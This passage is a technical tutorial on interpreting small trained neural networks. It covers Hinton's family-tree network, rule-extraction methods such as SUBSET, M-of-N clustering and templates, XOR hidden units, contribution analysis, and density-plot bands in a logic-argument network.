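The classic example of naming units from their weights is the network Hinton trained on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each tree has 12 people in three generations, and the two match person for person. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria and James are married, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife, Margaret, and Jennifer's husband, Charles, have no parents in the tree.

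The network receives a person and one of 12 relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew or niece. It must turn on the output unit of everyone who has that relationship to the person. For Colin and "aunt", the answers are Margaret and Jennifer. According to the data-set page for *Kinship* (Hinton, 1986), 104 of the 288 possible person-relationship pairs have an answer. Each of the two family trees supplies 52 of them: 12 about parents, 10 about husbands and wives, 12 about sons and daughters, 6 about brothers and sisters, 4 about uncles and aunts, and 8 about nephews and nieces. In a later lecture, *Learning to predict the next word*, Hinton gave the number of facts as 112. Counting each answer separately gives that figure, because the eight questions about uncles and aunts have two answers each.

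The network has five layers:

| Layer | Units |
|---|---|
| Input | 24 for people, 12 for relationships |
| Second | 6 fed by the people, 6 fed by the relationships |
| Central | 12 |
| Fourth | 6 |
| Output | 24, one for each person |

Each layer feeds every unit in the next, except at the second layer, where the two groups stay separate. This gives 576 weights, not counting biases. Hinton interpreted the 144 weights from the 24 people to their six hidden units in most detail. Six units are too few for each person to have one, so the network has to represent people by patterns of activity.

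Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions, adjusting the weights after each of 1,500 sweeps through the training set. By the end, every output unit that should have been on had an activity above 0.8, and every other output unit was below 0.2.

He then displayed the 144 weights in six blocks, one for each hidden unit, in the format now known as a Hinton diagram. Each weight is a rectangle, white if positive and black if negative, with an area that shows the weight's size. If the rectangles are squares, a weight four times as large is only twice as wide, so comparing widths understates the difference. The diagram shows every weight, so it needs no cutoff, but its patterns are easy to see only because the people are in the order described earlier.

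### The three units that Hinton named

Unit 1 separates the English from the Italians. According to the lecture, its weights are all positive from the English people and all negative from the Italians. If twelve positive and twelve negative weights were assigned to the people at random, they would split by nationality only about once in 1.35 million tries. The feature is useful because the answer to a question always has the same nationality as the person in it, so knowing the nationality halves the number of possible answers.

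Unit 2 encodes generation. It has large positive weights from the four grandparents in each tree, large negative weights from the two grandchildren, and weights near zero from the six people in between. The middle generation therefore produces intermediate activity, so the unit distinguishes three generations, although the training data contains no explicit reference to generations. A cutoff on weight size would wrongly discard half the people as irrelevant, because their small weights identify them as the middle generation.

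Unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. In the lecture, Hinton listed Andrew, Christine, James, Jennifer and Charles as the English people with negative weights. They make up the right-hand side of the tree. In his later survey, *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, the caption to the weights labels unit 4 as the one that encodes the branch, so the list of people identifies the unit more reliably than its number.

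The table combines these descriptions for the English tree.

| People | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher, Penelope | positive | large positive | not negative |
| Andrew, Christine | positive | large positive | negative |
| Arthur, Margaret, Victoria | positive | near zero | not negative |
| James, Jennifer, Charles | positive | near zero | negative |
| Colin, Charlotte | positive | large negative | not negative |

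Searching for exceptions rules out some other names. "No parents in the tree" describes the people at the top of unit 2's list, but it also describes Margaret and Charles, whose weights are near zero. For unit 6, "descended from Andrew and Christine, or one of that couple" would include Colin and Charlotte, who are not on the list, and exclude Charles, who is. "Right-hand branch" fits if it means a person's family by birth, or by marriage for those with no parents in the tree, and if the two grandchildren, who descend from both sides, don't count.

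The name "grandparent, neither or grandchild" fits unit 2 exactly as well as "generation". Everyone in the oldest generation is a grandparent, everyone in the youngest is a grandchild, and nobody in the middle is either, so no weight in the network could be evidence for one name over the other. Separating the two names would require someone in the oldest generation of the trees who has no grandchildren.

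### What the three names leave out

None of the six person units encodes sex, which Hinton found surprising at first. He thought this was probably because each of the twelve relationships determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), which makes the sex of the person in the question redundant. One of the six units fed by the relationships only predicts the sex of the answer.

The questions support this explanation. The only ones asked about both Christopher and Penelope are who their son and daughter are, and the answers are the same for both parents. The network could therefore give the couple identical weights and still answer every question about them correctly. If the relationships had included "spouse", identical weights would have given both of them the same spouse. Hinton expected that including such a word would have put more pressure on the network to encode sex.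 A network can lack a feature that seems obvious to people because the training questions don't require it.

Hinton did not name units 3, 4 and 5 in the 1986 paper. He reported only that none of them encodes sex and that most of the units other than unit 1 ignore nationality. The lecture and the survey also name only three of the six units. The lecture slides, by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, list nationality, generation and branch as the features the six units learn, which could suggest that these three features account for all six units.

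Those three features are not enough for the task. Margaret and Victoria have the same entries in every column of the table, but Margaret's husband is Arthur and Victoria's is James. James and Charles also have matching entries but different wives. To answer correctly, the network must represent some other difference between the people in each pair. That difference could lie in the unnamed units or in finer variations among the weights of the named ones. Half of the 144 weights have no interpretation in any of these accounts.

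### What the test questions add

Hinton ran the procedure twice, from different random starting weights, and tested each network on the four questions he had left out of training. One network answered all four correctly and the other answered three. He counted an answer as correct if the right output unit had activity above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. In the lecture, he reported two or three correct out of four over several runs. Either result is far better than guessing among 24 people, though the two networks gave only eight test answers in total. The data-set page reports that FOIL, a program that learns logical rules, answered 78 of 80 test questions correctly over 20 repetitions.

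Hinton argued that good generalisation shows that the network has extracted the same structure that people see in the family trees. A high score can't confirm the name of any particular unit, but the four test cases he displayed give more specific evidence. In all of them, the network also slightly activated the matching person in the other tree. We would expect this from the weights, because most of the person units respond almost identically to an English person and the matching Italian.

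### Why this network was readable

The inputs made the units much easier to interpret. Each of the six units receives input only from the one-hot group of people, so each weight belongs to one named person, and ranking the weights also ranks the people by the net input they produce. The relationships enter the network separately and can't affect these units. Hinton also had only six blocks of weights to examine, and complete family trees to sort the people by. Without the trees, the list for unit 2 would be 24 names in an order with no apparent meaning.

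Hinton also introduced weight decay, specifically to make the weights easier to interpret. After each update, he reduced every weight by 0.2%. Over 1,500 updates, the decay alone would shrink a weight to about 5% of its starting size. Since the starting weights lay between −0.3 and 0.3, a weight that did nothing to reduce the error would end up below 0.02. For the remaining weights, the decay eventually balanced the push from the error, so each weight's final size indicated how useful it was. Hinton trained the network longer to reach this balance, since without decay it needed only 573 sweeps to reach negligible error.

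Weight decay can also make a list of strong connections misleading. Hinton noted that it sometimes causes two units to develop very similar weights, each half the size it would be if a single unit did the same job. Decay favours this split for the same reason that it spreads weight evenly across identical inputs. Someone ranking units by weight size may then place both copies too low, and someone counting features may count the same feature twice. Comparing the complete weight lists of every pair of units reveals such copies.

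*Family trees / kinship task*, an informal modern re-implementation, shows the weights from a run without decay. Three of the six person units separate the English from the Italians, and two of those three also separate the branches of the family. Two other units encode generation, with opposite signs. The features match single units less neatly than Hinton's names suggest. The lack of decay may not be the reason, because the re-implementation also changed the activation function, the error measure, the starting weights and part of the family tree.

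## Writing a rule for the unit and finding its part in the answer

A name such as "flies" or "generation" shows which inputs belong together, but it doesn't specify how many of them the unit needs or which others can block it. A rule specifies both, and it predicts whether the unit is on for every input pattern. A rule such as "on when at least two of A, B and C are on" can therefore be refuted by a single pattern with the opposite result. Writing such a rule requires the raw weights, the bias and a boundary between "on" and "off". For a sigmoid unit, the boundary is usually a net input of zero, where the activity is 0.5.

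### Searching for sets of inputs that are enough

The most direct method is to list every set of conditions that guarantees a net input above zero, whatever the other inputs are. The example unit from earlier sections has weights of 4, 3, −6 and 0.5 for A, B, C and D, and a bias of −2. The search starts with the positive weights. If nothing inhibits the unit, A alone is enough (4 − 2 = 2), and so is B (3 − 2 = 1), but D is not (0.5 − 2 = −1.5). A and B together are also enough, but the two shorter sets already cover that case. The next step is to find negative weights that could undo each set. C can undo either, because its weight of −6 outweighs the surplus of 2 or 1. This gives two rules, "A and not C" and "B and not C", which together match the earlier reading, "A or B, and not C".

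Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, called this kind of search SUBSET and described it as the state of the art. The search assumes that every activity is close to 0 or 1, so a connection contributes either its whole weight or nothing. An input with a positive weight can then appear in a rule only as "A", and one with a negative weight only as "not C", which removes many candidates. (They wrote the bias as a threshold that is subtracted, so a bias of −2 here would be 2 in their notation.)

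Many subsets remain to be searched, because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets: 16 for four inputs, about a million for 20 and about 10¹⁵ for 50. The list of rules can grow almost as fast as the search. If a unit has 20 equal positive weights and needs any ten of those inputs, it has 184,756 rules of ten conditions each, and none is redundant.

One remedy is to cap the number of conditions in a rule. With a cap of four, there are 251,175 sets to check for 50 inputs, but the search misses any rule that needs more than four conditions. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano used a cap of four in 1988 and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik instead limited how many sets their own program could return for each unit.

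They tried the program on a network that recognises promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The network received 57 positions of a DNA sequence, each coded as four one-hot inputs, one per letter. SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total. The rules average about five conditions each, so a biologist could easily read any one of them but could hardly keep all 322 in mind.

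The rules were also repetitive. Under three rules in a shortened set that Towell and Shavlik printed, one region of the promoter is present if a and b hold, if a and d hold, or if b and d hold. Together these mean "any two of a, b and d", but the reader has to notice that.

### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik designed a second method to find M-of-N rules directly. An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true, so it is an "and" when M equals N and an "or" when M is 1. The method treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so a rule only needs to count how many of them are true.

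Suppose a unit has weights of 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and −0.1 for A, B, C and D, and a bias of −3.1. The method has six steps.

1. Cluster the weights. Start with each weight in its own group and keep merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25. A, B and C form one group and D stays alone.
2. Replace each weight by its group's average. A, B and C now all have a weight of 2.0.
3. Drop any group that cannot matter. With none, one, two or three of A, B and C on, the net input without D is −3.1, −1.1, 0.9 or 2.9. Adding −0.1 never moves it across zero, so D can go.
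4. Refit the bias, keeping the weights fixed, to repair any damage from the earlier steps. Here any bias between −4 and −2 gives the same division of the inputs, so −3.1 can stay.
5. State the rule with its numbers. The unit is on when 2.0 times the number of active inputs among A, B and C exceeds 3.1.
6. Remove the numbers if possible. Since 3.1/2.0 = 1.55, the rule becomes "at least two of A, B, C".

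The final rule gives the same output as the original unit on all 16 input patterns. SUBSET would have needed three rules for the same unit, one for each pair.

Averaging can introduce mistakes when the net input is close to zero. If D is disconnected and the bias is changed to −3.95, A and B together give 0.15, A and C give 0.05, and B and C give −0.05, so the unit computes "A, and at least one of B and C". After averaging, all three pairs give 0.05 and the rule is still "at least two of A, B, C". This rule is wrong for one of the eight patterns and doesn't show that the unit needs A to turn on. Running the original unit on every pattern reveals the error.

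Whether a group of inputs can change a unit's result depends on the group's size as well as its weights. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Towell and Shavlik, works through a unit with three strong inputs whose weights average 6.1, four weak inputs whose weights average 1.1, and a threshold of 10.9. One strong input and all four weak ones give 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two strong inputs alone give 12.2, which is above it. The weak inputs therefore never change the result, and the rule is "at least two of the three strong inputs". With a fifth weak input of the same weight, one strong input and all five weak ones would give 11.6, so the weak group could change the result.

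For larger units, Towell and Shavlik added a test based on the training data. Their program presented each training case, set the input from one group to zero and checked whether this switched the unit on or off. It deleted groups that never made a difference. This test is less strict than the arithmetic one, because it can delete a group that matters only for inputs missing from the training data.

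Some units need more than one group in their rule. Towell and Shavlik gave the example of a unit that is on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. This is equivalent to three rules: at least two of the first four are true; at least one of the first four and at least two of the last three are true; or all of the last three are true. Writing the same thing as plain conjunctions would take 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules.

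On the promoter task, the rules from this method classified new sequences about as accurately as the network itself, and significantly better than the SUBSET rules did. But Towell and Shavlik had built each network from rules that biologists had already written down, giving large starting weights to the connections used in those rules, and then trained it. Every hidden unit therefore had a name before training, and they assumed that training left its meaning roughly intact. In their earlier paper, they state that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions. Thrun made the same objection to most methods that turn each unit into its own rule. These methods work best with sparse connections and binary activities, and some researchers had to use special training or starting weights to get those conditions.

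A kinship or logic network trained from random weights has unnamed hidden units, and its weights may not fall into clear groups. The six steps still apply to any list of weights, but the reader has to name each unit and check that each group is real.

### Fitting a template

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer began with an ideal set of weights for each possible rule, which they called a template. They then looked for the template closest to the unit's actual weights.

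For inputs of 0 and 1, the template for "at least n of these m conditions" has a weight of p for each plain condition, −p for each negated one and 0 for every other input. Its bias is (0.5 + q − n)p, where q is the number of negated conditions. If k of the conditions are true, the weighted sum is (k − q)p, so the net input is (k − n + 0.5)p. This equals p/2 when k = n and −p/2 when k = n − 1. For "at least two of A, B, C" with p = 2, the template has weights of 2, 2, 2 and 0 and a bias of −3, close to the worked unit's 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, −0.1 and −3.1.

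A unit with k inputs has 2k·3ᵏ⁻¹ possible rules of this form, which is 393,660 for ten inputs and over 46 billion for 20. Alexander and Mozer avoided checking most of them by coding inputs as −1 and 1. The template's bias is then (1 + m − 2n)p, and they needed to check at most one template for each choice of n and m, the one that uses the m largest weights with their actual signs. Templates whose bias has the opposite sign to the unit's can also be skipped, which leaves 30 candidates for ten inputs and 110 for 20.

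For each candidate, a formula gives the value of p that brings the template closest to the real weights. The extraction error is the remaining squared distance, as a percentage of the squared length of the weights and bias.

The worked unit can be made to fit by recoding its inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, which halves the weights to 1.05, 1.0, 0.95 and −0.05 and makes the bias −0.15. Six candidate rules remain. "At least two of A, B, C" fits best, with p = 1 and an extraction error of 1%. The runner-up, "at least three of A, B, C and not-D", has an error of 32%. The method therefore finds the same rule as clustering, and also measures how much better that rule fits than the alternatives.

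It also assumes, as clustering does, that activities are nearly binary. A small p, such as 1, suggests that they are not. In Alexander and Mozer's networks for simple logic problems, the average p was between 2.7 and 6.2, the extraction error was at most 2.2%, and the extracted rules classified every pattern correctly. When they reduced the promoter network to one rule of the form "at least five of these", accuracy on new sequences fell from 94.2% to 87.6%.

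Their network for congressional voting predicted well, but its weights explained little. It predicted the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes and was right for 95.7% of the members left out of training. The rule that the method extracted most often was no less accurate, at 95.9%. Under this rule, a member's vote on freezing physicians' fees can be enough to class them as a Democrat. Otherwise, at least five of six other votes have to match the rule's list: the budget, a ban on anti-satellite tests, the MX missile, immigration, cuts to a synthetic-fuels corporation and education spending.

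The six votes have no obvious subject in common. Votes that follow party lines tend to be correlated, so training may put weight on any of them. The rule was also only the most frequent result over many training runs. It identifies a set of votes that predict party. It doesn't explain why Democrats voted that way, and it isn't evidence that the votes it omits divided the parties less.

### Two units with the same input weights

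A correct rule for a hidden unit describes how the unit responds to its inputs, but not how it affects the network's output. The standard example of this gap is XOR ("exclusive or"), the task of turning an output on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Two hidden units are enough for this task, but a single unit with a sigmoid or step function can't do it, because its output would have to rise when one input turns on and fall when the other does too.

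In a hand-built network with two inputs, each of two hidden units has an activity of 1 if its net input is above zero and 0 otherwise. Both units have input weights of 1 and 1, but the first has a bias of −0.5 and the second has a bias of −1.5. Their net inputs are 0.5 and −0.5 when one input is on, and 1.5 and 0.5 when both are on. The first unit therefore computes OR and the second computes AND, although a list of their strongest connections would be identical.

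Their roles in the network depend on the output weights. The table shows four output units that could use these same two hidden units.

| Output weight from OR unit | Output weight from AND unit | Output bias | Output is on for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | exactly one input (XOR) |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | neither or both |
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | both |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | at least one |

In the XOR network, the AND unit cancels the OR unit's support when both inputs are on. In the second and third networks it supports the answer, and in the fourth it has no effect. Its input weights, bias and activity are the same in all four, so "detects both inputs" correctly describes what turns the unit on in each network, whatever its effect on the answer.

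The same pattern appeared in a trained network on a larger scale. One of the MONK's problems, a set of artificial tests for learning programs, is to recognise cases in which exactly two of six features have their first listed value. Alexander and Mozer extracted one rule for "at least two" and one for "at least three" from a network with two hidden units that solved this problem. The output combines them as "at least two but not at least three". XOR is built the same way, with counts of one and two.

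### Reading the output weights

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, called the pattern of a unit's outgoing connections its "projective field". Its counterpart, the receptive field, is the pattern of incoming connections. The paper's subtitle is "neural function arises from both receptive and projective fields". The two hidden XOR units have the same receptive field, apart from the bias, but opposite projective fields.

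After ranking a hidden unit's inputs by weight, the reader ranks the output units by the weight they receive from it. For Hinton's family-tree network, both would be lists of people, although the layers between the hidden unit and the outputs make the second list harder to obtain. If the hidden unit feeds the outputs directly, a positive output weight means that the unit's activity is evidence for that answer, and a negative one means that it is evidence against. When the input weight and the output weight are both negative, the input supports the answer by suppressing a unit that counts against it.

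A reader can then substitute the hidden units' rules into the output unit's rule. In the XOR network, the output rule is "the OR unit and not the AND unit". Replacing each unit's name with its rule gives "at least one input and not both".

Substitution fails when hidden activities are not close to 0 or 1. The unit with the rule "at least two of A, B, C" has sigmoid activities between 0.67 and 0.95 when the rule holds and between 0.04 and 0.27 when it doesn't. Suppose it feeds an output unit with a weight of 4 and a bias of −3. The output's net input is above zero only if the hidden activity exceeds 0.75. The activity is 0.73 with A and B on, which leaves the output off, and about 0.95 with all three on, which turns it on. The output therefore computes "all of A, B and C". Each unit's rule is correct by itself, but substituting one into the other wrongly implies that any two inputs will turn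 the output on.

Towell and Shavlik dealt with this by making the sigmoid at least five times as steep before refitting the biases. A factor of five moves the worked unit's activities above 0.97 or below 0.01. That makes substitution safe, but the result describes the altered network, so the reader still has to compare that network with the original.

Looking at hidden activities without the output weights can also mislead. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria examined a network with 300 hidden units that had learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable English words without error. He used principal components analysis, which summarises many correlated measurements by a few combined ones, to plot the hidden activities for words containing the letter i. Irregular words such as "give" fell among words whose i is pronounced differently. The network pronounced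 "give" correctly, so the information had to be somewhere in the hidden layer. Bullinaria's explanation was that the analysis ignores the output weights, and therefore which hidden units matter more. A difference of 0.1 in an activity with an output weight of 10 moves the output by 1, while a difference of 0.5 with an output weight of 0.2 moves it by only 0.1. The second difference nevertheless dominates the plot.

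### Measuring contributions case by case

In 1989, Sanger proposed contribution analysis, which combines activities and output weights. Shultz and Elman describe the method in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*. A hidden unit's contribution to an output in a particular case is its activity times its output weight, like an input's contribution to a net input, but multiplied by the sign of the correct answer, which is 1 if the output should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution therefore pushes the output towards the correct answer, and a negative one pushes it away.

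The table gives the contributions in the hand-built XOR network, with the bias included as the output weight of a unit that is always on.

| Inputs on | Correct output | OR unit | AND unit | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | off | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| one | on | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | off | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The AND unit contributes only in the last row, although the output weights of 1 and −1 might suggest that the two units are equally important. In that row, the OR unit pushes the output towards the wrong answer, and the AND unit cancels the push. The network still needs the OR unit for the two cases with one input on. The OR unit errs in the last row because it cannot tell one active input from two.

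With only four patterns, the contributions can be read directly. For larger tasks, Sanger arranged them in a three-way table of output units, hidden units and input patterns, and applied principal components analysis to slices of it. Shultz and Elman extended this to networks with direct connections from the inputs to the outputs, where the hidden units supply only part of the output's net input. XOR needs just one hidden unit if both inputs also feed the output directly. With direct weights of 1 and 1, an AND unit with an output weight of −2, and an output bias of −0.5, the output's net input is −0.5 when neither input is on, 0.5 when one is on and −0.5 when both are on. Someone who looked only at the hidden layer would see that the AND unit suppresses the output when both inputs are on, but would miss the direct contributions it cancels.

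Shultz and Elman trained three networks of this kind to add two numbers from 0 to 9 and report whether the sum was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. The hidden unit mainly separated "equal" from "unequal". It did not have to do the addition, as the task's name might suggest, because units add up their inputs anyway and the direct connections could supply the sum. In networks that compared products instead, both the hidden units and the inputs contributed to the main distinction between "greater" and "less".

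One drawback of multiplying by the sign of the correct answer is that the analyst adds information the network does not have when it responds to an input. Shultz and Elman noticed the effect when a network had to tell apart two interlocking spirals. Their analysis treated opposite points on the two spirals alike, partly because multiplying by the sign had flipped all the contributions for one spiral. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the sign and used only the activity times the output weight. In the XOR table, this makes the OR unit's contribution 1 whenever the unit is on. That describes the unit more simply but no longer shows where it helps and where it hinders. For a small network, a reader can list both versions.

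Measuring a unit's contribution, unlike reading its weights, requires running the network, and the measurement's usefulness depends on which cases are chosen. Contributions also don't always show a separate role for each unit. In Shultz and Elman's networks for a version of XOR with continuous inputs, the hidden units separated the four regions only in combination.

### Two units doing one job

Contributions can also be misleading when two hidden units are copies. If we replace the OR unit in the hand-built network with two identical OR units, each with an output weight of 0.5, the network's answers don't change. But each copy contributes only half as much as the AND unit when all three are active. A ranking by contribution would then put the AND unit first, although the two copies it cancels contribute just as much together.

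When one input is on, removing one copy reduces the output's net input to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is not above zero, so the network fails those two cases. Doubling the remaining copy's output weight fixes them, which shows that one unit is enough, even though the removal test alone makes each copy look essential.

Training can produce this arrangement on its own. In one sigmoid network with three hidden units trained on XOR, two of the units had learned the same logical function, and each supplied half of the weight at the output. Deleting one changed the network's classifications, and doubling the other's output weight restored them. Hinton had noticed similar pairs at half strength in networks trained with weight decay.

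Two units can have the same rule but different input weights, so comparing weight lists won't reveal every such pair. The reader should therefore also compare the units' rules before assigning roles.

### When a rule is too long to count

A unit with k inputs is determined by its k weights and a bias. A rule with more than k + 1 conditions is longer than the list of numbers it is meant to explain, and a rule that repeats every weight just restates the unit in different notation. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that only an exact copy of a unit avoids all errors. Adding back the small weights that a rule leaves out makes the rule more accurate but harder to read.

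Towell and Shavlik's program kept the numbers in a rule if removing them would turn it into more than five rules. One of the promoter rules therefore remained a sum of seven counts with seven different multipliers. Alexander and Mozer objected that such expressions are too detailed for people to interpret and reason about. Towell and Shavlik could reply that their rules were more accurate on the promoter task, and that biologists already used similar tables of weights. Both points are fair, but a table of weights is a summary to calculate with. A reasonable standard for an interpretation is that someone who has the rule, but not the weights, can tell whether the unit will be on for a new input without adding up decimals.

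A long list may also mean that the reader has chosen the wrong kind of rule. Written as plain conjunctions, "exactly two of six" takes 15 rules with six conditions each. One of the hidden units in Rumelhart and colleagues' symmetry detector is a harder case. Its weights have magnitudes of about 14.2, 7.2 and 3.6, so they form no group larger than two, and a subset search gives seven rules with 24 conditions in total. A single rule can replace these seven, though a method that only counts conditions could not produce it. The magnitudes are in a ratio of about 4:2:1, like the place values of a three-digit binary number. If inputs 1, 3 and 5 are read as one such number and inputs 6, 4 and 2 as another, the unit is on exactly when the first number is larger, which accounts for all 28 patterns that turn it on.

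A short rule needs a record of how often it agrees with the network, because it may describe the task better than it describes the network. In some of Towell and Shavlik's tests on the MONK's problems, the extracted rules classified every case correctly, while the network made mistakes on cases outside its training set. The clustering had removed the small weights that caused the mistakes. On the promoter training data, their M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time on the cases the network got wrong.

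## Checking the reading against activations and interventions

A single agreement score, such as the 99% for the promoter rules, can hide where a rule goes wrong, so a reader needs several tests of the rule. The table lists five, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Predict the unit's activity on every input, or on a held-out sample | The rule is wrong about what turns the unit on |
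| Look at the inputs behind every level of activity, including the middle | The rule covers only part of the unit's range |
| Ablate (remove) the unit and see which answers change | The network doesn't depend on the unit in the way the reader supposed, or other units can do the same job |
| Change one weight and predict the effect | The rule fits the unit's past activity but gets the arithmetic behind it wrong |
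| Replace the unit with the rule and measure the network's accuracy | The rule leaves out something that later units need |

Predicting and inspecting a unit's activity can show what the unit responds to, and this only requires running the network. Finding out what depends on the unit requires altering the network.

### Predicting activity at every level

For the example unit with four binary inputs, a reader can check the rule on all sixteen patterns, and a computer can check every pattern for a unit with 20 inputs. With 50 inputs, the reader has to draw a sample. If a rule makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen patterns, its true error rate is probably below 1%, because a rule with a higher error rate would do this less than 5% of the time.

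It is best to count mistakes separately for inputs that turn the unit on and inputs that leave it off. One unit described below has near-zero activity for 456 of 576 inputs, so a rule that always predicts "off" would be right 79% of the time without identifying what turns the unit on.

A unit's weaker responses can be just as informative as its strongest ones. One example is the value unit (a unit with a bell-shaped activation function) in Dawson's chord classifier that responds to an even split of positive and negative weights. *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* gives its activity for all 144 chords (twelve types in twelve keys). It is 0.99 or more for the 72 evenly split chords, zero for the 24 whose four weights all have the same sign, and between 0.11 and 0.20 for the other 48. Dawson explains the middle group by the intervals between the notes, with a separate explanation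 for each half of the group. Counting signs also explains it, because in all 48 chords three notes have weights of one sign and the fourth has a weight of the other.

The count also gives roughly the right activities. Suppose that all the weights have the same size, w. In the middle chords, three notes of one sign and one of the other give a net input of size 2w. The centre of the bell is close to zero for this unit, so these chords' activity of 0.15 corresponds to a net input of about 0.78, which makes w about 0.39. Four notes of the same sign then give a net input of about 1.55 and an activity of about 0.0005, which agrees with the zero that Dawson reports.

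A network can also base an answer on low activity in its hidden units. Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, trained a network with four hidden value units to separate 4,208 descriptions of edible mushrooms from 3,916 descriptions of mushrooms that are poisonous or not recommended. Three of the hidden units mostly detect signs of poison. For 4,064 of the edible descriptions (97%), none of the four units is active, and the network answers "edible" because it has detected no signs of poison. A reader who looked only at each unit's strongest inputs would miss how the network usually reaches that answer.

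The other 144 edible descriptions strongly activate hidden unit 2, but so do many poisonous ones. The network separates the two groups with hidden unit 0, which responds to a class of edible mushrooms, most clearly those that smell of almond or anise.

### The logic network and its bands

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, turned the inspection of all activity levels into a regular procedure. They applied it to a network that judges short logical arguments, using a set of 576 that Bechtel and Abrahamsen had devised. Each argument has a first premise that joins two letters, a second premise with one letter, and a conclusion with one letter. Any letter may have a "not" in front of it. The set has four types of argument, and these are valid examples of each:

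| Type | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then B | A | B |
| Modus tollens | If A then C | not C | not A |
| Alternative syllogism | D or A | not D | A |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Not both C and D | C | not D |

The network has 14 inputs that describe the argument, 10 hidden value units and 3 outputs that indicate the argument's type and whether it is valid. Berkeley's *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* sets out the analysis in five steps.

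1. Train a network of value units on the task.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again and record the activity of each hidden unit.
3. Draw a jittered density plot for each hidden unit. Each pattern is one dot, and its horizontal position shows the activity. Its vertical position is random, which keeps the dots from covering one another.
4. Mark the bands, which are separate clusters of dots along the horizontal scale.
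5. Find the definite features of each band, meaning the properties that all its patterns share.

A definite feature is either unary, meaning an input that has the same value in every pattern of the band, or binary, meaning a pair of inputs that are always equal or always opposite in the band. If a band contains only the patterns (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the first input is a unary feature because it is always on, and the other two form a binary feature because they are always equal. *Analysis on the Input Sets* (Gunay, 2000) describes a program that displays the information needed to find both kinds. Within the band, an input with a standard deviation of zero is a unary feature, and a pair with a correlation of 1 or −1 is a binary feature.

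Small bands can have definite features by chance. If 14 inputs are independent and each is on half the time, a random set of six patterns will have, on average, nearly three pairs of inputs that are always equal or always opposite. In a random set of twelve, the average falls to 0.04. However, an input that is on in 95% of all patterns will still be on throughout a random set of twelve more than half the time. The reader should therefore compare how common a feature is inside and outside the band.

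The procedure also depends on the activation function. Dawson and Medler report that Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues didn't find bands to be typical of logistic units, although *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music* notes that some other types of unit have them.

### Hidden units 8 and 3

Hidden unit 8 was the easiest to interpret. Berkeley gives these figures for its three bands:

| Band | Arguments | Mean activity | Inputs 3 and 4 | Connective |
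|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0, 1 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1, 1 | if … then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1, 0 | not both |

The connective predicts the band for all 576 arguments, so the reading "unit 8 detects the connective" passes the prediction test. A reader who had instead divided the activities at 0.5 would have called the unit a detector of "not both", because the activities for "or" and "if … then" differ only within the low range.

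Hidden unit 3 is more typical of the network:

| Band | Arguments | Median activity | Definite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 456 | 0.00 | none |
| B | 12 | 0.81 | The connective is "or"; the first letter has a "not" and is also the letter in the conclusion; the second letter is also the letter in the second premise; neither the second premise nor the conclusion has a "not" |
| C | 86 | 0.99 | The first letter is also the letter in the conclusion; the second letter is also the letter in the second premise |

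These counts add up to 554, so 22 arguments are unaccounted for, perhaps because of a misprint. The argument "Not A or B; B; therefore A" has all the features of band B.

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues often found bands near zero activity that had no definite features. They concluded that such a band contains all the patterns that the unit's other bands are not sensitive to. This is a reasonable account of band A, because leftover patterns need not have anything in common. But a band without definite features can still follow an exact rule. Suppose a band contains every pattern in which an odd number of three inputs is on: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Each input is on in half the patterns and every pair is uncorrelated, so a search for unary and binary features would find nothing.

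A pattern can also have all of a band's definite features without belonging to the band. All 12 arguments in band B have both definite features of band C, but they produce less activity. Definite features describe what the members of a band share. To use them as a rule for the unit, the reader also has to find every pattern with those features and check which band it falls in.

### The network's "rule" for modus ponens

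Every valid modus ponens argument puts hidden units 2, 7 and 8 in band B and the other seven in band A. Unit 8's activity in band B is about 0.11, so this combination includes one of the low bands that a cut-off at 0.5 would merge.

Berkeley collected the definite features of these ten bands and compared them with the textbook rule. Two letters have the same sign if both have a "not" or neither does.

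| Condition for valid modus ponens | Textbook rule | Network's bands |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if … then" | yes | yes |
| The second premise has the first letter | yes | yes |
| The conclusion has the second letter | yes | yes |
| The second premise has the same sign as the first letter | yes | yes |
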